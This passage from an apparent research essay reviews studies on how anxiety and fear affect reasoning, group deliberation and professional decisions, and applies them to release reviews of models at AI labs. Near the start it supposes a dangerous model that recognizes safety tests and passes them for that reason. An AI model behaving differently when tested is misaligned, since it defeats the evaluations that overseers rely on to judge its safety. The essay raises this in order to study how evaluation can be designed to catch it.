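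However, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, the limit falls to 0.1%. The lab should then still hold the model back after two passes and release it only after a third, which would lower the chance to about 0.02%. Checking that seems endless to one person can therefore be the minimum for someone who thinks a miss would be worse.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that passing one test does not make a dangerous model more likely to pass the next. A dangerous model that recognizes tests could pass all three for that reason. A worried reviewer would then be right to distrust the passes, but repeating the same kind of test would not help. The lab would need a test that the model cannot recognize.

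## Experiments on reasoning and group deliberation

After gathering evidence about a model, reviewers usually meet to weigh it. Anxiety seems to slightly reduce the mental capacity available for reasoning, and stress can make people choose before they have looked at every option. But in some experiments anxious people are more open-minded than angry ones, and one anxious member may help a group notice danger. Researchers have hardly studied groups in which nearly everyone is worried, as may now be the case on some teams at AI labs.

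### Working memory

Reasoning about a complicated case requires keeping several facts in mind at once. Psychologists test this ability by having people repeat lists of digits, remember items while doing something else, or say whether each letter in a sequence matches the one three places earlier. Moran (2016), in *Anxiety and Working Memory*, combined 177 samples totaling 22,061 people and found that anxious people did worse. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations after 20 extreme results were removed, which means a calm person picked at random would outscore an anxious one about 59% of the time.

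The gap was 0.45 in the 11 samples that measured worry, which fits the idea that "what if" thoughts compete with the task. But with so few samples, it was not clearly larger than the gap for bodily arousal (0.33). People without a clinical diagnosis, who are the better comparison for most AI developers, showed a gap of 0.25.

Unpublished theses gave much the same result as journal articles, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the result. But the studies compared different people, so anxiety may not have caused the differences between them. When a study divided people into more than two levels of anxiety, Moran compared only the highest and lowest groups, which exaggerates the difference between typical people.

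Anxious people might still reach the right answer if they take longer. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* pooled 58 studies with 8,292 people and largely supported attentional control theory. Anxious people were less efficient but not less effective, and the gap was larger when the mental load was high. They had trouble with ignoring distractions and switching between tasks, but not with keeping track of changing information.

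Moran's results fit the theory less well. Anxious people scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on tests of keeping track of changing information, of which the letter-matching task is a common example. The gap was not clearly larger when people had to remember items while doing something else than when they only had to remember them. It is therefore unclear whether a worried reviewer only needs more time or also makes more mistakes. Either effect looks modest, but these tests use neutral material such as letters and digits, while a safety reviewer reads transcripts of models behaving badly.

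### Deciding too early

Stress can also harm decisions by making people consider fewer of their options. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan published an experiment in which 101 students solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, some under threat of electric shock. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. How students scanned the options was related to whether they answered correctly, so the results are evidence about the quality of their decisions as well as their effort.

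The students may have hurried to get out of an unpleasant experiment. If so, the result applies best to decisions that bring relief, such as approving a model when that would end three weeks of late nights before a launch. It applies less well to a reviewer's worry about superintelligence, because approving one model cannot end that worry.

### Putting a decision off

Experiments on delay are harder to find, perhaps because a one-hour session is too short to show someone putting off a decision for months. In 1977, the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann offered a theory that covers both haste and delay. They argued that people think most carefully under moderate stress, when every option looks risky but they still hope to find a better one and believe they have time to look. People who think they have run out of time take the first way out they see, while those who have given up hope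 of a better option avoid the decision by postponing it or leaving it to someone else.

Working at a frontier lab could produce either reaction. A rival's launch date makes time seem short, and a developer who thinks releasing a model and holding it back are both dangerous may think no good option exists.

The theory did poorly in a test on real companies. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, analyzed questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants or were planning to. Only one of four measures of careful thinking, the number of alternatives considered, had a curved relationship with stress, and that relationship was weak. But executives may not remember their own decisions accurately, and expanding a factory probably frightens few of them, so this result isn't strong evidence against the theory.

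*Coping with Uncertainty*, an analysis of 102 people's accounts of their decisions, suggests another reason people get stuck. The decision makers distinguished between not understanding a situation, lacking information, and being unable to tell which option was better. Another test can supply missing information, but it may not help a reviewer who knows the facts and finds both options equally bad. That reviewer could keep ordering tests indefinitely. The accounts concern uncertainty in general, though, and don't show whether anxious people get stuck more often.

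People's confidence that they can cope may matter too. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a "challenge" state, in which people find a situation demanding but think they can handle it, from a "threat" state, in which they think they can't. The experimenters used encouraging or discouraging feedback to create the two states, then asked participants to estimate quantities. Those who received discouraging feedback adjusted their estimates less from the first number that came to mind. In Keinan's experiment, by contrast, students' control over the source of stress made no difference. Perhaps confidence in one's ability to do the task matters more than control over the threat.

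The evidence is patchy, but a plausible reading is that people tend to rush when deciding will end their distress and stall when every choice leaves them with something to dread. If so, the same worried team might approve a routine model too quickly and argue for months about an alarming one. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying both conditions in one experiment.

### Open minds and extra effort

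Political scientists have reported more favorable effects of anxiety. In *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* (2008), Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and two colleagues made some participants anxious, angry or enthusiastic, then had all participants look up George W. Bush and John Kerry, the main candidates in the 2004 US presidential election. According to the University of Michigan's *Powerful emotions affect how voters seek political information* (2008), all three emotional groups said they were more interested in the campaign than relaxed participants did, but spent less time looking for information. The paper's own summary mentions reduced searching only for anger.

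In a second experiment, realistic political threats provoked several emotions, but only anxiety led participants to search more and learn more. People can learn useful facts about candidates without reasoning well about them. The first experiment also gives reason to be cautious about surveys, because people who say that worry makes them pay more attention may be wrong.

Valentino's later work suggests that anxious people read opposing views only when they expect to need them. *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions* (University of Michigan, 2009) describes an experiment in which anxious people who expected to defend their position in a debate looked for a balance of viewpoints. When they didn't expect to defend it, anxiety pushed them toward information from their favorite candidate alone. A worried evaluator who has to answer a skeptical colleague might therefore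 read more fairly than one whose report nobody will question.

MacKuen, Wolak and colleagues (2010), in *Civic Engagements*, contrasted anxiety with aversion, the angry dislike that people feel toward familiar opponents. Aversion made people defend their own side, while anxiety made them more willing to consider opposing views and to compromise. At an AI lab, anxiety could therefore help a worried safety team and a product team listen to each other. But it could also lead to a worse decision if a tester who correctly thinks a model is dangerous settles for a shorter delay instead of holding out.

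Frightened people also did better than angry ones in an experiment on a fictional election. The Association for Psychological Science's *An angry voter is an ignorant voter* reports that those primed for fear thought about the candidates in a more deliberate and organized way. Keinan, however, found that threatened people thought in a less organized way than calm ones. Both results can be true if fear disrupts thinking, but less than anger does. Many of the findings in favor of anxiety depend partly on comparing it with anger.

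The favorable results look weaker when researchers combine many studies. Funck and Lau's *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search* found a weak link between anxiety and searching for information when people reported their own searching, but none when researchers measured it objectively. It also found little reliable evidence that emotions change how much voters rely on shortcuts or on evidence.

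*The associations between discrete emotions and political learning*, by Graf, Donath and colleagues, covers a broader set of outcomes, including discussion and knowledge, in 66 publications with more than 100,000 participants. People with stronger emotions engaged more with politics, but the significant correlations were only 0.05 to 0.13. Among negative emotions, the link was clearest for anger, which affective intelligence theory associates with habit. So there is some evidence that emotion is associated with effort, but very little that anxiety improves reasoning.

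### Pooling what a group knows

A group can reason badly even if each member reasons well, because members tend to talk about what they all know already. Garold Stasser and William Titus described this bias in the 1980s and offered a simple explanation:

chance that someone mentions a fact = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here n is the number of members who know the fact, and p is the chance that a given one of them brings it up. Suppose four people review a model and p is 0.3. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a suspicious transcript that only one of them has read has a 30% chance.

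If worry about looking foolish lowered p to 0.2, these chances would fall to 59% for a fact everyone knows and 20% for a fact only one person knows. The group would lose a third of the facts that only one person knows, but less than a quarter of those that everyone knows. If worry about the model instead raised p to 0.5, the chances would be 94% and 50%. Anxiety could therefore, in principle, weaken or strengthen this bias, and no experiment seems to have directly tested how stress changes it.

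The most closely related evidence is encouraging. In *Good effects of bad feelings*, Kooij-de Bode, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2010) divided information among the members of some groups and gave every member of other groups all of it. When the information was divided, groups whose members were more prone to negative feelings used it more thoroughly and made better decisions. This is one of the few favorable results that concern the quality of a decision. But this trait, which psychologists call "negative affectivity", includes a tendency toward anger, sadness and guilt as well as anxiety.

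*The Interactive Effects of Mood and Trait Negative Affect* reports a related experiment with 175 groups. Among groups low in negative affectivity (the tendency to have negative feelings), those in a good mood made worse decisions than those in a neutral or bad mood. Mood made no such difference in groups with more of this tendency. The comparison with neutral groups suggests that good moods did harm, rather than that bad moods helped. Habitual worriers might therefore be most useful to a lab when people are excited about an upcoming launch.

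### Noticing danger and passing on a warning

One person's warning has to reach somebody who can act on it. In 2012, Tsachi Ein-Dor and Orgad Tal tested whether people would deliver such a warning, using 80 students who thought they were taking part in a study of artistic taste. As Jarrett (2012) describes in *The advantage of having an anxiously attached person on your team*, each student clicked "OK" on an error message, and the computer then appeared to wipe its hard drive. An actress playing the experimenter sent the student for help.

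On the way, the students encountered a person with a survey, a request to do some photocopying, a posted request to wait, and someone who had dropped a pile of papers. Students with more attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear that other people won't be there when needed, let these obstacles delay them less.

The result may not apply to people who worry about AI. Attachment anxiety is mostly about relationships, and neuroticism, a broader tendency toward worry and other negative feelings, did not predict how directly students went for help. The students had also been told to get help and had no reason to expect an argument. A tester at a lab may have to persuade a director who wants to release the model, which is much harder than refusing to do some photocopying.

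Ein-Dor and colleagues had earlier put groups of three in a room that slowly filled with harmless smoke, apparently from a faulty computer. The experiment involved 138 students, according to Live Science's *Your Most Awkward Friends May Save Your Life*. *Facing danger* (Ein-Dor, 2014) reports that each extra point of attachment anxiety in a group was associated with noticing the smoke 11.5 seconds sooner. The most anxious member noticed it first more often than chance would predict.

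Every room in the experiment had smoke, though, so the results cannot show whether anxious students were better at telling danger from safety or just more inclined to raise an alarm. Ein-Dor also cites experiments in which people with more attachment anxiety detected lies more accurately and won more money at poker. These are better evidence that anxious people can tell real threats from false ones, because a poker player who treats every bet as a bluff will lose money.

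### One worrier or a whole group of them

Outside judges rated groups with a mix of attachment styles as more effective at dealing with the smoke than groups whose members were alike. Ein-Dor explains this as a division of labor: anxious members notice the danger, avoidant members (who rely on themselves and keep their distance from others) act quickly, and secure members organize everyone else.

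A later study of 52 student project teams also found better grades in mixed teams, but only if the members got on well. It measured the mix as the gap between a team's highest and lowest scores. A team with a wide gap usually has at least one very anxious member, so the benefit could come from that person rather than from the mix.

These studies provide little evidence about groups in which everyone is anxious, because few such groups would have formed. If a quarter of the students in the smoke experiment were highly anxious and the researchers assigned them at random, the chance that all three members of a group were highly anxious was 1 in 64, so we would expect fewer than one such group among the 46.

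Experiments on mood are more relevant, because researchers can put a whole group into the same state. Groups that watched a sad film and then talked about it did better on difficult decisions than groups that watched it but could not discuss it. This result may not apply to worried AI developers, because the experiment used sadness rather than anxiety and the film lasted only minutes.

Knight and Eisenkraft, in *Positive is usually good, negative is not always bad*, pooled 39 studies of shared feelings in 2,799 groups. Shared negative feelings tended to improve a group's performance if their cause lay outside the group or if the group met only once, and to harm it if the cause lay inside the group or if its members kept working together. A safety team at a frontier lab keeps working together, so shared worry may harm its performance. It is debatable whether the cause of that worry lies outside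 the group, since the team's own company built the model.

None of these experiments compared groups full of anxious people with groups containing only one or two, on a decision with a known right answer. That is the most important comparison for a lab where worry is widespread, and there may be no experiment that makes it.

Worry can also spread after a team has formed. Shu et al. (2017) studied vicarious anxiety, which people feel when they see others facing a threat, and examined its possible purpose and whether its effects last. If anxiety spreads through a team, averaging the members' risk estimates won't remove its influence. For example, worry that adds four percentage points to one member's estimate raises a four-person team's average by one point, but it raises the average by four points if it affects every member equally.

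How worry affects a group's decisions depends on how the group combines its members' judgments. Suppose three reviewers at the earlier lab, which has 10 dangerous and 90 safe models, read separate evidence of equal quality. Relaxed reviewers flag a model when its warning score passes 1.5, and worried reviewers flag it when the score passes 0.5. As before, missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

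| Review team | Total cost if any one reviewer can block a model | Total cost if two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Three relaxed | 41.9 | 101.2 |
| One worried, two relaxed | 43.7 | 69.7 |
| Three worried | 61.0 | 33.9 |

Three worried reviewers do worst when each has a veto, because they block 60 safe models, and best when two must agree to block a model, because the vote filters out many of their false alarms. The vote helps only if they judge separately. If they persuade each other to adopt a shared reading of the evidence that is no better than one reviewer's, the vote filters out nothing, and their total loss rises from 33.9 to 59.5, the same as for one worried reviewer working alone.

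## Field studies of professionals who decide under fear

Doctors, executives and investors make decisions that will matter to them the next day, which few laboratory groups do, and researchers have studied how fear affects some of these decisions. Frightened professionals were mostly more cautious, but their caution often protected themselves more than the people their decisions affected. The effect of fear depended heavily on what they were afraid of. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, give vaccination as an example. Fear of a disease leads people to get the injection, while fear of side effects leads them to refuse it.

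### Emergency doctors and chest pain

Emergency doctors see many patients whose chest pain is probably harmless, and must decide whether to admit them or send them home. The decision resembles a release review at an AI lab, because dangerous cases are uncommon and missing one is much worse than a false alarm. A missed heart attack can also bring a malpractice suit.

Katz, Williams and colleagues (2005), in *Emergency Physicians' Fear of Malpractice in Evaluating Patients*, surveyed 33 doctors at two university hospitals and examined how they had handled 1,134 patients with possible heart trouble. The study divided the doctors into three groups by how much they feared a malpractice claim. The most fearful group's odds of sending a low-risk patient home were about one-third those of the least fearful group. The most fearful doctors were also more likely to use intensive care or monitored beds,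 and they ordered more chest X-rays and more blood tests for heart damage. A general dislike of risk did not explain the differences.

AHRQ's *Fear of malpractice prompts emergency physicians to practice defensive medicine*, a US government summary, reports the first result as "66 percent less likely", but the 66% is a reduction in the odds, not the probability. If the least fearful doctors had sent home 60% of their low-risk patients, the most fearful would have sent home about 34%, which is 44% fewer. The result is also imprecise because each group had only about 11 doctors, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 88%.

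A much larger study found no such link. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, matched questionnaires from 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts to 392,676 visits. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, clinicians' fear of malpractice was unrelated to how often they admitted patients. But the analysis combined all kinds of medical complaints, many of which leave a doctor little choice about admission. And the clinicians answered the questionnaire in 2020, more than two years after the last visit.

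The threat of a lawsuit may matter most when doctors treat chest pain. Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, analyzed 1.16 million low-risk visits across the United States. When a state had one more paid malpractice claim per 100,000 residents, the admission rate for these patients was 3.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 16.6%. Admissions for actual heart attacks, where the decision is usually obvious, did not clearly change. However, the study measured lawsuits rather than fear, and doctors' fear doesn't closely follow their legal risk. According to I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013), doctors who worried more about lawsuits ordered more tests for elderly patients whether or not their state had reformed its malpractice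 laws.

### Whether the caution caught more disease

Quinn and colleagues could not have detected whether the extra admissions saved enough patients to be worthwhile. To keep their sample low-risk, they excluded everyone who stayed in the hospital for three days or more or died within 30 days. This probably removed the patients who gained most from a cautious doctor or lost most from a careless one.

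The US military offers a better test, because active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared them with patients who could sue, and also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go elsewhere. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence that more of them died or were readmitted. But soldiers are healthier than most people, so extra tests might catch more disease in other patients.

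Other research has mostly found the same. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater threat of lawsuits is associated with better care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and 5 found limited evidence of one. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review grouped subtle legal reforms with direct measures such as claims, which may have hidden a real effect. Doctors often don't know the details of the law, so they may not react when it changes.

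By contrast, Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals were more common after states capped the damages patients could win. According to Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability*, the study compared five such states with others. One guess that would reconcile the findings is that the threat of large payouts pushes hospital managers to fix unsafe procedures but pushes individual doctors to order extra blood tests.

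The extra tests do seem to achieve too little to justify them. *The "NUTS" Statistic* estimates that a doctor would have to order 4,737 medically unnecessary blood tests for heart damage to avoid one lawsuit. If the tests help patients about as rarely, most of these studies would miss the benefit, so they are better evidence that the benefit is small than that there is none. In signal detection terms, fearful doctors appear to lower their threshold for acting, and nothing suggests that they get better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

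### Fear of harming a patient and fear of a lawsuit

Doctors who order a needless test may be afraid for the patient, for themselves, or for both. In *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues (2022) asked 1,122 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts about each fear separately. On a scale from 1 to 6, the clinicians averaged 4.40 for fear of a mistake that harms a patient and 3.40 for fear of a mistake that gets them sued. Experienced clinicians were less afraid of both, and the difference was larger for lawsuits.

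Fear of lawsuits and fear of harming patients had a correlation of 0.53. A researcher who asks only about lawsuits will therefore also pick up some fear of harming patients, and may wrongly attribute the caution it causes to fear of lawsuits. Ostrovsky and colleagues suspect that fear of harm could be the more important cause of excessive testing, but they did not measure testing.

Fear of blame and fear for the patient should lead to different behavior when a doctor can refuse a difficult case. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced a malpractice claim. About 36% said they now ordered more tests, 22% avoided certain patients and 20% avoided certain procedures. A doctor afraid only for the patient would rarely have a reason to turn the patient away. An AI evaluator who feared blame might avoid working on the most dangerous models,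 which need the best evaluators.

### Nokia's optimistic reports

Fear of blame makes doctors too quick to act on a possible danger, whereas fear of superiors made managers at Nokia too slow to report one. Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, to 34% by 2010, and the company later left the phone business. Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with executives, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to find out why Nokia declined.

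Nokia's top managers had known about the iPhone for roughly a year before its launch, and were afraid of it. Most middle managers were not, and some thought it was a bad phone because it lacked fast mobile internet. The middle managers were afraid of their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting, and of losing their standing, projects or jobs.

Executives and middle managers each made worse decisions because of the other group's fear. Executives who feared rivals and poor quarterly results demanded new phones faster. Middle managers agreed to deadlines they did not believe in, then concealed the delays. One recalled a supervisor having staff move the points on a chart so that progress would look better to executives. Some teams that knew they were late said nothing, hoping that another team would have to admit a delay first. Executives favored the managers who promised most.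 One executive remembered that phones came out a year or two late, but people always said they were only a month or two away, so nobody began improvements that would have taken six months.

The theory that threats make organizations rigid explains only part of this. Vuori and Huy argue that the executives stuck to their course because the reports they received made it look as if it was working. Open-minded leaders at an AI company could likewise make a bad release decision if frightened staff had filtered the evidence.

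People can hide bad news out of fear, though they can also do it out of calculated self-interest alone. One Nokia manager knew that reporting a problem early would be better for him but still could not do it, and compared this to putting off a visit to the dentist. When Vuori and Huy checked with 27 people, 22 confirmed that they had meant fear as an emotion.

Most of this evidence is what people recalled after the company had failed, and they may have found it easier to admit that they were afraid to speak than that they hadn't noticed a problem. But Vuori and Huy also found news reports and private notes from the time that mention fear. They sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers, and 34 of the 37 who replied agreed with the main points, though people who disagreed may have been less likely to reply.

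One failed company also cannot show how often frightened managers succeed. Vuori and Huy point out that Apple employees feared Steve Jobs too, but he knew the technology well enough that they could not easily mislead him. Nokia's top executives included no software experts. Fear of superiors may therefore do the most damage when the superiors cannot check what they are told.

Nokia's board later tried to reduce this fear. It set new rules for discussions with top managers and had them generate many strategic options rather than defend one, according to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), which describes a further study by Vuori and Huy. They credit the board's approach with helping Nokia change its strategy.

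### Anxious executives and their advisers

Michael Mannor and three colleagues studied executives' anxiety about their own jobs in *Heavy lies the crown* (2016). They interviewed 84 chief executives and other leaders and found that the more anxious ones took fewer strategic risks, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *How anxiety affects CEO decision making* (2016). An account from Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business adds that anxiety reduced risk taking even more in difficult situations. Anxious chief executives in those situations were also more likely to surround themselves with loyalists.

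Mannor and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a supportive team buffers an executive against threats. The choice of advisers could matter more for safety than the caution, since loyal advisers are probably the least willing to say that a launch should wait. A supportive adviser can still be frank, though, and an executive may accept criticism more easily from someone they trust.

Taking fewer strategic risks is not always good strategy. In Notre Dame Business' *Heavy Lies the Crown*, Mannor declines to say how much anxiety is right, and says that even a timid chief executive might suit an industry in difficult conditions. At an AI lab, an executive anxious about losing customers could see holding a model back as the risky strategy.

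### Investors reminded of a crash

When frightened people act cautiously, it is usually unclear whether they see more danger or tolerate less of it. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, separated the two explanations in an experiment at a financial trade fair. Half of the participating finance professionals saw a graph of a stock market crash and answered questions about how they would invest during one. The others did the same for a boom. Everyone then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much of it to put into a risky investment that was profitable on average.

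Professionals who had thought about a crash were more fearful and invested 45% of the money, compared with 58% for those who had thought about a boom, even though everyone knew the odds. In a second task with unknown odds, the crash group again invested less, but its guesses about the odds were no more pessimistic. Fear seemed to make these experienced professionals accept less risk without changing how much risk they saw, as the theory of risk as feelings predicts.

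Attempts to repeat the result with other people have failed. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, found that the crash and boom scenarios did not change students' investments or systematically affect their emotions. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, ran four online experiments with 1,939 people and used stronger methods to frighten them in the last three. Even when these methods changed participants' emotions, they did not significantly change how much participants invested. Participants who felt better in general took more risk, but fear in particular did not seem to matter.

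Alempaki and colleagues offer three explanations: the original result was a fluke, it was real but exaggerated, or it applies only to financial professionals. The third is plausible because a crash threatens a trader's income and reputation but means little to most students. The online participants in the first experiment could also win only a few dollars. None of these repetitions used finance professionals, so it is still uncertain whether the original result holds for them, and even less certain whether it holds for AI developers.

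### One risk traded for another

Avoiding one danger can expose people to another that frightens them less. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the following months with those in earlier years. He estimated that more people died on the road because they avoided flying than died as passengers on the four hijacked flights.

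The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, which nobody can observe. New security checks had also made flying slower, so fear was not the only reason to drive. Other researchers have argued that the extra deaths were concentrated in the Northeast, where people were not driving much more than before, and that stress had made them drive worse. If they are right, fear still caused deaths, but not by making people drive instead of fly.

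The same kind of trade-off occurs in hospitals. Smulowitz and colleagues note that patients admitted without good reason risk infections, treatment errors and loss of physical fitness. A doctor who fears missing a heart attack will probably hear about it if they do, but may never connect an admission with an infection that appears a week later.

Anxiety can also protect people from one kind of danger but not others. Lee, Wadsworth and Hotopf (2006) followed a large group of British people born in 1946. Those who had been anxious as adolescents had fewer fatal accidents as young adults, but more deaths from other causes later in life. Few young adults die in accidents, so the first result depends on a small number of deaths. Conditions that accompany anxiety, such as illness or poverty, may have caused the later deaths, rather than anxiety itself. Still, it makes sense that anxiety would do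 more to prevent car crashes than heart disease.

A lab that holds back a model might make the same trade as the nervous travelers. Suppose the harm a model does is proportional to its number of users. If a delay sends a third of them to a rival's model that is three times as dangerous per user, and the rest use no model, the delay prevents no harm. If the rival's model is only twice as dangerous, the delay prevents a third of the harm. Road deaths can be counted, but a lab has to guess how dangerous its rival's model is, and it profits from guessing high because a high guess favors release.

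### What people feared and which mistakes brought blame

The table sorts the findings by what people were afraid of.

| Fear | Who felt it | What they did | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming others | Emergency clinicians | Unknown, because researchers rarely separate it from fear of lawsuits | Unknown |
| Blame | Emergency doctors | Ordered more tests and, in some studies, admitted more patients; some avoided difficult cases | Little sign that patients benefited |
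| Superiors and loss of position | Nokia's middle managers | Hid delays and promised too much | No, it misled the executives |
| Rivals and investors | Nokia's top managers | Set unrealistic deadlines | No, given how their staff responded |
| Job anxiety in general | Chief executives | Took fewer strategic risks, chose loyal advisers | Unknown |
| Financial loss | Finance professionals | Invested less | No, on average, if the effect is real |
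| Harm to oneself | Air travelers | Drove instead | Probably not |

Fear of blame and of superiors has the worst record in these studies. This may be partly because researchers chose to study malpractice and Nokia because something had gone wrong. A more basic reason to expect it is that people who fear harming others have a motive to weigh that harm correctly, while people who fear blame weigh their own punishment, which can differ widely from the harm.

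The earlier lab shows how much this can matter. It has 10 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless block. Suppose its reviewers now choose the threshold that minimizes the blame they expect.

| Blame for a miss, compared with a needless block | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times as much | 1.0 | 37.2 | 57 |
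| The same | 7.6 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 200 times as much | 0.02 | 81.5 | 82 |

Fear of blame does not worsen reviewers' decisions when the blame for each mistake matches the harm it does. Reviewers who are blamed equally for approving a dangerous model and for blocking a safe one behave like Nokia's middle managers and let most of the dangerous models through. Those who are blamed far too much for approving a dangerous model behave like the most defensive doctors and do little better than a lab that blocks every model, with a loss of 90.

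### Which of these AI developers feel

AI developers who talk about their fear mostly describe fear of harm. Jacob Coxon, for example, was frightened of the next model Anthropic would train, not of a lawsuit or a manager. Researchers have studied how this fear affects professional decisions less than they have studied the effects of other fears, so the poor record of defensive medicine doesn't show that worry like Coxon's is harmful.

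But the same people may also fear blame, as emergency clinicians do. A tester who delays a launch over a false alarm will probably get complaints that week, whereas the harm from a missed danger may appear months later and be hard to trace to anyone. That would discourage testers from speaking up, and the dismissed OpenAI researchers warned of a chilling effect on their colleagues. A public scandal could have the opposite effect by making a missed danger more embarrassing than a false alarm.

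Lab staff differ from Nokia's middle managers in two ways that should help them speak up. Many of them fear the product itself, which gives them a stronger reason to argue about it even when that is unpleasant. They can also leave more easily. Many Nokia managers lived in Finland and could not see a better employer there, while AI researchers can move to a rival or to an outside evaluator such as METR. However, a few people at Nokia who already had money and a reputation did challenge the executives, who ignored them.

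Executives at frontier labs may have more in common with those at Nokia. They too face strong rivals and impatient investors, and they can pass that pressure on to staff by setting a launch date. A testing team that has promised to finish by then has a reason to report that the work is going well.

Labs could find out which fear is more common by adapting Ostrovsky and colleagues' two questions. Labs would ask reviewers how much they fear harming people by mistake, and how much they fear that a mistake would damage their own careers. The survey would have to be anonymous, and staff would have to believe it was. At Nokia, people kept their real feelings out of emails because they suspected the company was reading them.

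## What hazardous industries have learned about lasting unease

Doctors who feared lawsuits and Nokia managers who feared their bosses had too much of the wrong kind of fear. Safety researchers in aviation, nuclear power and oil drilling have mostly studied the opposite problem, in which people stop fearing something dangerous after working with it for years. They recommend a mild, lasting worry called chronic unease. Their reasoning is persuasive, but there is almost no direct evidence that uneasy managers have fewer accidents. The organizations that inspired the idea also understood their technology far better than AI labs understand theirs.

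### Forgetting to be afraid

According to Flin's *Enhancing Safety Performance*, the British psychologist James Reason introduced the term "chronic unease" in 1997. Reason's *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) compares a mine with a nuclear plant. Miners stay fairly wary because they can see what might kill them. At a nuclear plant, many layers of protection stand between the staff and the hazard, including automatic shutdowns, written procedures and trained operators. Each layer has gaps, but a disaster happens only when the gaps in all the layers line up. The staff can therefore leave gaps open for years without harm, and conclude that carrying on as before is safe.

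Reason also applies this to banking. Before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore. The treasurer later admitted there was no excuse for not making the discrepancy the top priority, but "there was always something else more pressing". Reason's remedy is "not forgetting to be afraid".

A group of researchers at Berkeley studied hazardous organizations that rarely had serious accidents, beginning with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that also ran a nuclear plant. They called these high-reliability organizations. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld described five habits that such organizations share. One is "preoccupation with failure". *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) explains that these organizations believe their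 systems can fail in ways nobody has yet seen, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. *High-Reliability Health Care* describes how their staff also report small problems while they are still easy to fix. The other four habits are distrust of simple explanations, close attention to daily operations, readiness to recover from mistakes, and deference to whoever knows most about a problem.

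A team that finds no failures has good reason to suspect that its search is inadequate, but people can mistake the lack of failures for evidence of greater danger. A passed test should still lower the team's estimate of the danger a little. If the team grows more alarmed after every result, good or bad, it is no longer learning from its tests.

An organization can also be preoccupied with failure without anyone in it feeling anxious, because it can make searching for problems routine. But James Reason seems to want some anxiety as well. In a later chapter, *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, he recommends the grey squirrel as a model for its "chronic unease" and "twitchy vigilance".

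### What uneasy managers are like

Researchers used the term "chronic unease" for years without defining it. In *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) found only nine articles that described it and extracted five components from them. In *'Chronic unease' for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers at energy companies to see whether the same components came up.

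| Component | Meaning | Rank by frequency in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible thinking | Approaching a problem from several angles and questioning assumptions | 1 |
| Pessimism | Expecting things to go wrong | 2 |
| Propensity to worry | Reacting emotionally to possible failure | 3 |
| Vigilance | Staying alert to signs of trouble for long periods | 4 |
| Requisite imagination | Picturing how things could fail in future | 5 |

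Only the propensity to worry is clearly an emotion. Flin describes pessimism as an attitude to the future. It resembles defensive pessimism, although these managers expect failures in their plants more than in their own performance. The remaining components are thinking skills that a calm person could have. If those skills account for most of the safety benefit, a lab would gain more from testers' imagination than from their fear.

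The managers linked their unease to seeking information, showing commitment to safety, inspiring their staff, and setting clear goals and rewards. They thought it improved safety and had both good and bad effects on teamwork. They also said it was bad for business and for them personally. Losing business does not necessarily mean they made a mistake, since caution usually requires giving something up.

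These are managers' opinions about their own behavior, and how often a subject comes up in an interview is a poor guide to its importance. The research sponsor was also an oil and gas company that already taught its operational staff to feel "respectful unease", so some managers may have known that unease was the approved attitude.

Flin doubts that companies can easily teach unease, and suggests that the idea may be more useful for choosing managers than for training them. If so, a lab that wanted uneasy managers would have to keep the ones it has.

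### How much unease is enough

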